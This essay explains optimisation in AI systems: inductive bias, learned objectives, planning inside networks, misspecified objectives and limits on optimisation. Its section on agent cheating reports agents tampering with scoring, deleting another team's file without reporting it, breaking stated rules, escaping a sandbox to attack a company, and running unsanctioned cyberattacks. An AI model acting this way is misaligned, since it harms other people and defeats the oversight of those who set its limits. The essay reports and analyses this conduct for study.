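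Gradient descent reaches only one of them. The slopes of the loss are 2(a + 2b − 5) for a and 4(a + 2b − 5) for b, so b always moves twice as far as a. If both weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.05, the first three steps take the weights to (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), and later steps bring them closer to (1, 2).

The solution (1, 2) is the smallest exact solution, as measured by a² + b². That sum is 5 for (1, 2), 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). Lagrange's method gives the same answer. Minimising a² + b² subject to a + 2b = 5 requires 2a = λ and 2b = 2λ, so b = 2a, and the constraint then gives a = 1 and b = 2. Gradient descent has therefore solved a constrained problem that nobody specified, with zero loss as the constraint and small weights as the goal.

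Training ends at small weights because it starts at zero. If the weights start at (3, 0), they end at (3.4, 0.8), the exact solution nearest to that point. The result also depends on how the programmer writes the formula. If she replaces b with 10c and trains a and c from zero, the network can compute the same functions as before, but a ends at about 0.01 and b at about 2.49. A training procedure that always moved a and b by equal amounts would go from zero to about (1.67, 1.67).

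All these solutions fit the training example, but they give different outputs for new inputs. For inputs of 1 and 0, the network outputs 1 with weights of (1, 2), 3 with (3, 1) and 5 with (5, 0). More data can remove the ambiguity. If a second training example shows that the correct output for those inputs is 3, only (3, 1) fits both examples.

Researchers call a procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others its inductive bias. Nobody has a simple rule that describes the inductive bias of training in large neural networks.

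### Learned objectives

Because the loss doesn't fully determine what a model learns, a trained model may pursue a goal that differs from its training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the training objective the base objective. If the trained model itself searches for good outputs, they call the objective that guides its search the mesa-objective (a learned objective).

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and gets a reward for reaching a door. In these mazes, an agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, the second agent would navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the door.

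The two-weight network shows how inductive bias could decide between these goals. Suppose an object's score is *b* times its redness, plus *a* if it is a door, and the network is trained to give a red door a score of 1. If the red door has a redness of 1, gradient descent from zero reaches weights (*a*, *b*) of (0.5, 0.5), and a blue door and a red chair both score 0.5. If the camera instead records the door's redness as 3, the weights end at (0.1, 0.3). A blue door then scores 0.1 and an equally red chair scores 0.9. An agent that goes to the highest-scoring object would choose the chair over the blue door, even though its scores were perfect in training.

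Continuing to train the model after its release doesn't remove the problem. Hubinger told AXRP that each new input is still a test of how the model generalises from everything before it. Further training can correct a mistake only after the model has made it, which is too late if the mistake is catastrophic.

It is tempting to assume that a network trained by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards instead of correct answers, must want reward. In a simple version of the method, the network tries an action and the training procedure then changes the weights by

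η × (reward − average reward) × ∇ln p

where p is the probability that the network gave to that action. If the reward was above average, the action becomes more likely in similar situations. The reward therefore determines how the weights change, but the network doesn't have to represent it. A network that plays a board game may receive nothing but the state of the board as input, and it will go on playing in the same way after its trainers stop calculating rewards.

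Training selects networks that earn a lot of reward, but these networks need not pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching red things. Certain algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward eventually, but the proofs typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, which would soon destroy a robot.

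A model could still pursue reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already reason about what would score well, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that habit. Some game-playing systems also search for the moves with the highest predicted future reward, which makes predicted reward an explicit objective.

### Planning in a Sokoban network

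The most detailed evidence that trained networks can search internally comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied a type of network called DRC, which runs its three layers three times before each move. It learns by reinforcement learning alone, without a built-in planning algorithm or a model of the game's rules.

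In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the network's activations, the numbers it calculates as it runs. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a box would later leave each square and in which direction. Probes that used the activations did far better than probes that used only the board. When they made the network wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of calculation, the plans they decoded became more accurate.

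A probe can decode information that a network doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the activations. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the first step of the long route. The network had to work out the rest of the long route itself. In 200 levels the routes were for the player, and in another 200 they were for a box. After changes to the final layer, the network took the long route in 98.8% of the first set and 80.6% of the second. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%.

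Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a DRC network plans. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations that matches the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high value on a square means that the player or a box will later move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous move cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased accounts for only part of the difference.

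The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative. Where two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Knowing this, the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on boards 10 squares wide, solved a level 40 squares wide.

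Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned optimisers exist. The evidence that their network searches is strong, because it builds possible paths, discards some and selects among the rest. The evidence about its objective is more complicated. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1 points in training, but the values in the path channels don't fall as a path gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path is the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. Someone who only watched the network play might conclude that its objective favoured short paths, but its preference for them is a side effect of how it searches.

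The experiments also don't show how stable the network's goal is. Bush and colleagues give examples of the network adapting its plans to extra boxes and to walls that appear or disappear, so it can cope with new constraints. But in training, it could only do well by pushing boxes onto targets. To find out exactly what goal the network learned, researchers would need levels that separate this goal from others that earned the same reward in training, as the blue door does in the maze.

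### Planning ahead in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rhyming poetry is a good test of whether it plans, because the earlier words in a line have to lead up to the rhyme at the end.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, they found activations representing "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" activations, the line tended to end in "habit", and its earlier words changed to fit the new ending. They also inserted activations for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the next line ended with the chosen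 word 70% of the time.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. The model may not always plan, or the method may miss some of the model's plans. The paper estimates that its method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried.

Three studies from 2026 looked for the same ability in models that anyone can download. The most positive, *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), found planning in all 23 models it tested, which had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Altering the activations at a single token near the end of the first line changed the rhyme in the second. The researchers also removed the last word from second lines that the models had written, then had the model complete each line without seeing the first. The models supplied the original rhyme more often than chance,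 which suggests that the earlier words in the line had prepared for it.

A model could also rhyme without choosing the word in advance. If the first line ends in "fright", the model might write most of the second line and only then look back at "fright" for a rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested for this by replacing activations at either the last word of the first line or the line break. In most of the models, only the change at the last word had much effect. Even the largest model, with 70 billion weights, barely responded to changes at the line break, although a probe could decode the rhyme there. The exception was Gemma-3-27B, where changes at the line break redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. That figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs.

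*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts something as planning only if the planned word also shapes the words before it. In the simplest test, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", so it needs "an" if it is going to say "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, did this reliably. In couplets, altering the rhyme activations made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original wording did.

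All three studies found that activations near the end of the first line influence the rhyme, but their results differ on how often models write the next line to lead up to it. Part of the difference comes from the tests, since a model that looks back at the rhyming word can pass the steering test used by Maar and colleagues but not the line-break test. Hanna and Ameisen also found that models use different mechanisms for different planning tasks, and that planning improves with size. Larger models may therefore plan more than these results suggest.

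Planning a rhyming word in advance is weaker evidence of search than the Sokoban results. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented at least two candidate words, but the experiments don't show that it scored them against an objective. The goal of rhyming also came from the prompt, which asked for a couplet, and it lasted for one line. A satnav can plan a route to any address the driver enters without having a destination of its own. Similarly, a language model could plan well towards whatever its prompt requires without having a goal that lasts from one conversation to the next.

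### Models run as agents

An agent can have a clear goal even if the model inside it has none of its own, because people usually put the goal in the agent's instructions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model navigates a grid to a goal square. Its options are four moves, and its constraints are the walls and a limit on the number of steps. A programming agent has far more options, such as editing files and running commands, and its constraints include its permissions and its budget. Changing one sentence of its instructions can direct the same abilities to another task, so it does well on the test of whether a short change gives a system a new goal.

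Sometimes the code around the model does the optimising. Suppose a model writes a correct program one time in five. A short script runs it ten times, tests each program and keeps one that passes. If the attempts are independent and the tests are reliable, the chance of getting a correct program is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The script achieves this by selecting a program that passes the tests, which is its objective, without improving the model or having it compare the attempts.

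An agent can try several options and keep the best only when failed attempts do no harm. For example, it can write ten drafts of an email and send the best one. Once its actions have lasting effects, the agent is a controller. It can't, for instance, send all ten drafts and then keep the one that got the best reply.

### Evolution, breeding and gradient descent

People often compare training a network to evolution. Hubinger and colleagues do so to illustrate learned objectives. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet humans pursue goals of their own and sometimes decide not to have children. The two processes also have a mathematical likeness. An equation by the biologist Russell Lande gives the change in a population's average traits over one generation:

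Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of average traits, W̄ is mean fitness and G measures the heritable variation in the traits. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) calls this "literally gradient ascent". G acts as the learning rate. For example, if the logarithm of mean fitness rises by 0.1 for each extra millimetre of beak length, and the heritable variance in beak length is 2 square millimetres, the average beak grows by 0.2 millimetres in a generation.

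Evolution also has an inductive bias, because some traits vary more than others. Suppose fitness is highest whenever two traits satisfy a + 2b = 5, and the population average of each trait starts at zero. If a has four times the heritable variance of b, and the two vary independently and by constant amounts, a changes twice as fast as b. The averages end at (2.5, 1.25), instead of the (1, 2) they would reach if the variances were equal.

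Even random mutations can add up to gradient descent. Grimmer cites a 2021 result by Whitelam and colleagues, who showed that mutating a network's weights at random and keeping some of the changes approximates gradient descent with added noise. A single weight shows why. Suppose mutations are equally likely to raise or lower it by a small amount δ, and the loss rises by s for each unit that the weight increases. A mutation that lowers the weight reduces the loss and always survives. A mutation that raises the weight survives with probability e^(−βsδ), or roughly 1 − βsδ, where β is the strength of selection. The average change is then

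½(−δ) + ½δ(1 − βsδ) = −½βsδ²

This is downhill and proportional to the slope, as in gradient descent.

Grimmer objects that this survival rule comes from physics, not biology, but notes that Kucharavy and colleagues obtained a similar result from a population genetics model in 2023. Grimmer's own derivation covers more advanced training methods if they include a particular kind of random noise to represent genetic drift, but it applies only to asexual populations. The likeness also fails where selection lowers mean fitness, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma, because gradient descent with small enough steps lowers a fixed loss.

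Evolution and training differ in other ways that matter for learned goals. Gradient descent calculates the slope for every weight at each step, while evolution depends on useful variants arising. Gradient descent also directly changes the weights that produce a network's behaviour, whereas evolution changes genes, which build a brain that then learns from experience. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made it their conscious goal. A language model can represent a description of its own training objective, which might make that objective easier to learn, although a model can understand a goal without adopting it.

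Some writers on AI think training a model is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and where they live, much as developers choose a model's data, tasks and rewards. People bred dogs to live and work with them, and most breeds seldom attack anyone unprovoked. These writers aren't surprised that humans don't maximise their fitness in surroundings unlike those in which they evolved. They think a better test is how dogs behave in the homes people bred them for.

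The comparison is right about who sets the standard, but breeders can select only for what they observe. A dog whose ancestors were all calm around the family might be calm around everyone or only around people it knows, and the breeder may not find out which until a stranger visits. Breeding also depends on chance variation, as evolution does. A child's learning is closer to gradient descent in that respect, because experience directly changes the connections in the brain, but parents can't choose what the child's brain finds rewarding.

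## What happens when an AI system's objective or constraints leave something out?

Suppose an AI system manages a factory on a budget of 100. It can buy x units of output at 1 each and y units of safety at 2 each, and people value the result at ln x + ln y. The best plan, like the shopper's basket, is 50 of the first and 25 of the second, which scores 7.13. But the system's objective includes only output, so it buys 100 units of output and no safety.

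The system cuts safety to zero because safety uses up budget. Giving up one unit of safety frees enough budget for two more units of output, so the best plan for the objective has no safety left. People's score falls without limit as safety runs out. It is about 0 with 0.01 units left and about −4.6 with 0.0001. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

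An optimiser sacrifices something its objective or constraints omit only when that thing competes with the objective for resources. It would have no reason to remove safety measures that used no resources. If accidents stopped production, it would provide some safety, but only as much as increased output overall. The omitted thing can also be something nobody thought of as a resource. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, imagine a company that assigns time slots at the water cooler to cut queues, and so loses the conversations people used to have there.

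Early results can be misleading. Suppose the factory starts with 20 units of output and 40 of safety, which scores 6.68, and the system gives up one unit of safety at a time. The score rises to 7.13 over the first 15 steps, then falls. By step 30 it is back at 6.68 and still falling.

A constraint can stop the score from falling. If the system has to buy at least 10 units of safety, it buys exactly 10, along with 80 of output, and the score is 6.68. A floor of 25 would give the best plan, but whoever set it would already have to know that 25 was the best amount. A floor of 40 does no better than a floor of 10, and a floor of 60 exceeds the budget. A floor also protects only the thing it applies to. If people care about clean air as well, and neither the objective nor the constraints include it, the system will spend nothing on it.

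### When an omission is costly

In a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when any omission at all leads to disaster. They describe the world as a list of attributes that people care about, and assume that

- people always want more of every attribute, and their utility has no sudden jumps;
- every attribute uses up a shared resource, so that eventually more of one means less of another;
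- the system's objective rises with each attribute it includes, leaves out at least one, and never changes;
- the system pushes this objective as high as it will go;
- for any level of utility, the outcomes that reach it within the resource limit form a closed and bounded set, which mathematicians call compact. Going far enough in any direction leads to something either unaffordable or worse than that level.

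According to the theorem, the system will eventually bring people's utility down to any level we name, however low, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, a system could pursue some incomplete objective to the limit without keeping people's utility below every level we could name.

A simpler result, which needs fewer assumptions, is that if the system settles on a final state, that state has every omitted attribute at its minimum, for the same reason that the factory ends up with no safety.

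In the paper's own example, a system that recommends content, the loss is milder than the theorem describes. Utility to people is the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Their squares can add up to at most 100, and the objective includes only the first two. If the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, utility is 16. It can rise to 20 on the way, when all four are 5, but it ends at 14.1, with the first two at 7.07 and the last two at zero. People end up worse off, but the loss is limited because the last two stop at zero. A negative number has a positive square, so pushing them lower would also use up part of the 100.

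Real systems don't satisfy several of the theorem's assumptions. A badly run factory can often become both safer and more productive, because it wasn't using all its resources. Developers change objectives and stop training, whereas the theorem is about one objective pursued for ever. A trained model may also have learned a different objective from the one its developers specified. The NeurIPS 2020 reviewers liked the paper overall, but their concerns included whether its results apply to current real-world settings.

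Neth raises two more objections. One is that the omitted attribute may not be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gain in the others. In his example, people value the sum of happiness and beauty. Neither can be negative, and 2 to the power of happiness plus 2 to the power of beauty can be at most 20. Maximising happiness alone reduces beauty to zero and leaves a total of about 4.25. That is less than the world had if it started with 3 of each, but more than it had if it started with 2 of each.

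The other objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. If people score the factory as x times y, the plans rank the same as before, but the score can't go below zero, so the theorem no longer applies. The system still buys no safety and people still get the worst possible result, so compactness can't be the real explanation of the failure.

Neth proposes a condition that depends only on how people rank outcomes. The condition holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible outcome with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current one. A system that pursues the objective to the end will then leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. The factory meets this condition if it starts with any safety. This test is more useful than the theorem's because someone can apply it to a particular attribute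 without putting numbers on utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two solutions. First, people can require the system to leave every omitted attribute as it found it, so that any gain in the objective is a gain in utility. A factory that starts with 10 units of output, 25 of safety and 40 of unspent budget would then reach the best plan. Second, people can keep changing the objective. At each stage they include the attributes that add the most and the least utility for the resources they use, and the system trades one for the other while holding the rest fixed. Under the paper's assumptions, this leads to the best outcome. Neth replies that this method requires people to measure every attribute, and if they could do that, they would hardly need an incomplete objective.

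### Is some misspecification unavoidable?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI can't avoid leaving something out. An objective has to be an explicit formula, but human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave unusual cases undecided. People disagree about what counts as truthful or ethical, and even one person's choices are often inconsistent. Developers can train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its predictions as the reward, but that model makes mistakes too. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the problem to writing contracts, where lawyers also struggle to turn the parties' intentions into terms someone can apply.

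The argument is convincing for a system that people might ask to do anything, but weaker for narrow tasks. The program that looked for the square root of two had a complete objective for practical purposes, because it could change only one number.

An imperfect objective may also do little harm. Suppose the factory's objective includes both output and safety but weights them wrongly, as 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y. The system then buys 60 units of output and 20 of safety, and people's score is 7.09, which is barely below the best and far better than if the objective left safety out.

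Maier and colleagues recognise that harm depends on the type of error. They rely on recent mathematical work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. More optimisation keeps helping if huge errors in the objective are rarer than hugely good options, but it eventually does harm if they are more common.

Suppose one option in 1,000 is a loophole that scores higher than any ordinary option but is worthless to people. A system that tries 10 options at random and keeps the one with the highest score picks a loophole about 1% of the time. With the same objective, a system that tries 1,000 options picks a loophole 63% of the time, and one that tries 10,000 almost always does.

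Maier and colleagues conclude that harm from strong optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that developers need to limit optimisation because they can't find in advance the point where it becomes harmful. The first conclusion goes further than the evidence. They acknowledge that nobody can measure how large the errors are relative to the goal, so nobody knows whether large errors are more common. The mathematical results also cover only particular families of probability distributions. The case for a limit is stronger because it requires only that harm be possible. But Maier and colleagues don't say where the limit should be, beyond suggesting that developers stop training early or restrict what a model can represent.

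### Adding limits to training

Developers can try to limit a system by constraining or penalising its unwanted effects, keeping it close to an existing model, or making it optimise less.

In reinforcement learning, the usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. It specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads to each new situation, and the rewards. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a ceiling, d:

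maximise the average total reward

subject to average total cost ≤ d

The usual way to enforce a ceiling on average cost is the same adjustable penalty that brought a shopper's spending back to her budget. The learner maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, and the training procedure adjusts λ to bring the average cost to the ceiling.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 points and causes a collision on 3% of trips, or a slow one, which earns 6 points and causes none. The robot may collide on at most 1% of trips. The highest-scoring policy within that limit takes the fast route on one trip in three and averages 7.33 points per trip. For small problems with known probabilities, linear programming finds such a policy exactly.

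A learned multiplier may not find it. The two routes are equally good when λ is about 133 points per collision. Below that, the robot always prefers the fast route, and above it, the slow one. During training, λ can swing around 133 while the robot switches routes. The average over training may respect the ceiling even though the policy at any one moment does not. If the developers save the policy while λ is low, they release a robot that collides on 3% of its trips.

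A limit on the average number of collisions per trip also permits rare disasters, because one collision in every 100 trips gives the same average as 100 collisions on one trip in every 10,000. The robot may also have to collide with things during training to learn what causes collisions.

A fixed penalty is simpler, but it doesn't hold collisions at a chosen level, just as it didn't hold the shopper to £100. With a penalty of 150 points a collision, the fast route is worth 5.5 points and the slow one 6, so the robot always takes the slow one. If customers start paying more for speed and the fast route earns 12 points, it is worth 7.5 after the penalty, and the robot always takes it instead. A learned multiplier would rise to about 200 and bring average collisions back to the ceiling. As with the shopper, though, the policy that results from a fixed penalty is the best one at that penalty,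 so no policy with as few collisions would earn more.

Both methods work only if somebody notices and measures the harm. Nokhiz and colleagues propose treating harms to outsiders the way economists treat pollution, by giving each harm a penalty weight in the objective and adjusting the weights as the people affected respond. This would help with the water cooler once the employees complained.

The other two methods don't require a list of harms. When developers fine-tune a language model, they often subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the version they started with:

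average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

This leads to the softmax rule, with the reference model as the default and β setting the strength of the penalty for departing from it. The divergence is at most the gain in average reward divided by β. If rewards vary by at most 10 points and β is 5, the divergence can't exceed 2.

The penalty fails when a rare bad output has a high enough reward. Suppose the reference model produces a loophole once in 1,000 answers, again worth 10 extra points. At β = 5, the tuned model produces one 0.7% of the time, but at β = 1 it does so 96% of the time. The divergence is also a poor measure of harm. A model that always produced the loophole would have a divergence of only 6.9. That is 0.07 per word in a 100-word answer, and many harmless changes in wording could add up to the same total. If the reference model already behaves badly, the penalty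 does not correct that behaviour.

In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers, systems that deliberately limit how strongly they optimise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites her work among proposals to limit optimisation power as a safeguard against badly specified objectives. A quantiliser starts with a distribution of reasonably safe actions, such as those that people take in similar situations. It ranks them by the objective and picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so expected harm can increase by at most the same factor. If q is 10%, expected harm can increase at most tenfold, whatever the objective left out.

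The table shows how often each method picks a loophole when one option in 1,000 is a loophole and scores 10 points more than the rest.

| Method | Weak optimisation | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of n random options | 1% (n = 10) | 63% (n = 1,000) | Over 99.9% (n = 10,000) |
| Penalty for leaving the reference model | 0.7% (β = 5) | 13% (β = 2) | 96% (β = 1) |
| Quantiliser | 1% (top 10%) | 10% (top 1%) | 100% (top 0.1%) |

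If the loophole scored 20 extra points instead of 10, the rate at β = 5 would rise from 0.7% to 5%. A quantiliser's rate would stay the same because it uses only the ranking of the options, so even an enormous score for a terrible option can't push its rate above the limit.

The trade-off is that the quantiliser rarely finds anything new. If one action in a million is a brilliant solution, a quantiliser with q at 10% has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking it. The guarantee also weakens over many steps. An agent that picks from the top tenth at each of 20 steps could make a particular sequence of actions up to 10²⁰ times as likely.

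Optimising less doesn't fix the objective either. If the factory split its budget at random, its score would average 6.52. A quantiliser that picked from the tenth of those budgets with the highest output would average 5.16, which is much better than spending nothing on safety but worse than ignoring the objective.

People can also stop the system when they see things getting worse, which Neth regards as plausible but hard to do in practice. Starting from 20 units of output and 40 of safety, the factory's score first falls at the sixteenth step. If accidents take time to happen, so that people notice the fall 20 steps late, they stop the system with 92 units of output, 4 of safety and a score of 5.91, well below where it started. People also have to work out whether the system caused the fall, and the system has to let them switch it off.

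### How often agents cheat

Developers give agents limits in their instructions as well as in training. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the journalist Hamza Faisal (2026) describes scenarios that Gray Swan runs in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, the task was to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The objective left out the other teams' work, and an agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was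 still using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

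The order near the top is uncertain, as the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. The rate also differs greatly between models from the same company, which suggests that developers can change it a lot.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. This makes the scores harder to game, but also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the limits were clear to the agent. The company pays for these tests itself, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

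Other tests give very different rates. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Cheating is also hard to detect. Because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can record when an agent uses one. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to look for agents that went outside a task's scope or broke an explicit rule. It treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

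An agent's surroundings also affect whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although such agents rarely cheated when working alone. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents cheated. The rate at which an agent cheats alone may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in a team.

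Agents sometimes cheat even when they know the rule. The news site The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. A rule in an agent's instructions leaves the forbidden action available, so it is not a constraint in the mathematical sense. It works only if the model ranks breaking the rule low enough to choose another action. Removing a permission or cutting off the internet does shrink the feasible set, as long as the barrier holds. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

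A good result on one kind of task also may not carry over to another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model than the one at the top of Gray Swan's table. With its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside the task's limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did.

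### Rules or better goals?

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and two from late 2026 handle omissions differently. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft code that puts human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

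In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says that a model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value, but the model has to use judgement in situations that no instruction covers. OpenAI's reason is that more capable models will face such situations more often.

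Microsoft's and OpenAI's approaches would often lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an agent has to free up storage space, a rule forbids deleting other teams' files, and there is nothing else to delete. Under Microsoft's approach, the agent should stop and report that it couldn't finish. The same is true under OpenAI's if the rule is one of its firm boundaries. The approaches differ more when nobody has written a rule about other teams' files. Microsoft's requirement to fail rather than work around a rule doesn't help, because there is no rule. Under OpenAI's approach, the agent should realise that the user wouldn't want to destroy a colleague's work, and leave the file alone or ask.

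The case for rules is that people can check whether a model has followed them, and that a rule still applies when the reward for breaking it grows. A rule can also be useful when it makes a task impossible. If the factory's owners demand 60 units of safety but budget for only 50, a system that reports failure shows them that their requirements conflict, which quietly buying 50 would hide.

The argument for giving a system better goals is that rules cover only what their writers foresaw. A system can also do only the minimum a rule requires, as the factory does when it buys exactly 10 units of safety. The objective that slightly undervalued safety scored 7.09, while the one that ignored safety but required at least 10 units scored 6.68. But a model that uses judgement can persuade itself to make exceptions, as Claude Mythos Preview did. Training may also have given the model a somewhat different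 goal from the intended one.

The factory example suggests using both a better objective and a safety floor. With the better objective, the system buys 20 units of safety, so a floor of 10 doesn't change the plan. If training goes wrong and the system pursues only output, the floor forces it to buy 10 units, which keeps the score at 6.68. A modest rule therefore changes nothing when the goal is good and prevents the worst outcome when it is bad, as long as the system can't get round the rule and its designers thought to include safety.

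## Can a system's goal and constraints be inferred from its behaviour?

Developers can read the objective they wrote for a system, but observers of an animal, a shopper or a trained network often have only its behaviour to go on. They can make up a goal to fit any behaviour, as with the bottle cap. If a dog walks twice round a tree and lies down, we can say it wanted to do exactly that. According to the triviality objection, calling a system an optimiser is therefore uninformative. *Defining optimization* requires a good definition to resolve this objection, though it doesn't treat it as a serious challenge.

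We made up the dog's goal after watching the walk, and it doesn't help us predict the next one. Suppose we had said beforehand that the dog wanted shade, one of a few things that dogs plausibly want on a hot day. Without watching the dog, we can see where the shade is and whether a fence blocks the way. When the shadow moves in the afternoon, the dog should move too, and if it stays in the sun, we were wrong. We can test a claim that something optimises once we restrict the goals it might have, find out its constraints separately and predict what it will do when they change.

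### Choices that no ranking explains

Economists have worked out exactly when a shopper's purchases rule out every goal of a certain kind. Suppose a shopper has £100 to spend on rice and lentils on each of two days, and spends all of it. On Monday rice costs £1 a kilogram and lentils £2, and she buys 20 kilograms of rice and 40 of lentils. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 40 kilograms of rice and 20 of lentils. On each day, she could have bought the other day's basket for only £80.

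We assume that she always prefers more food to less. On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and another 20 kilograms of rice. She must prefer that larger basket to Tuesday's, but she chose Monday's basket over it, so she must rank Monday's above Tuesday's. By the same reasoning, her choice on Tuesday puts Tuesday's basket above Monday's. No ranking can do both, so she is not maximising any goal on which more food is always better, however odd her tastes. The argument needs the assumption that she prefers more food, because a shopper who didn't care what she ate would rank all baskets equally, and any purchase would then maximise her goal.

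The general test developed over several decades. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it from Paul Samuelson's first version in 1938 to a theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. Let xₜ be the basket that a shopper buys in situation t, and pₜ·x the cost of a basket x at that situation's prices. Then xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if she could have afforded xₛ when she bought xₜ, so that pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ. It is revealed preferred to xₛ if a chain of such comparisons links the two. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that

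if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, then pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ

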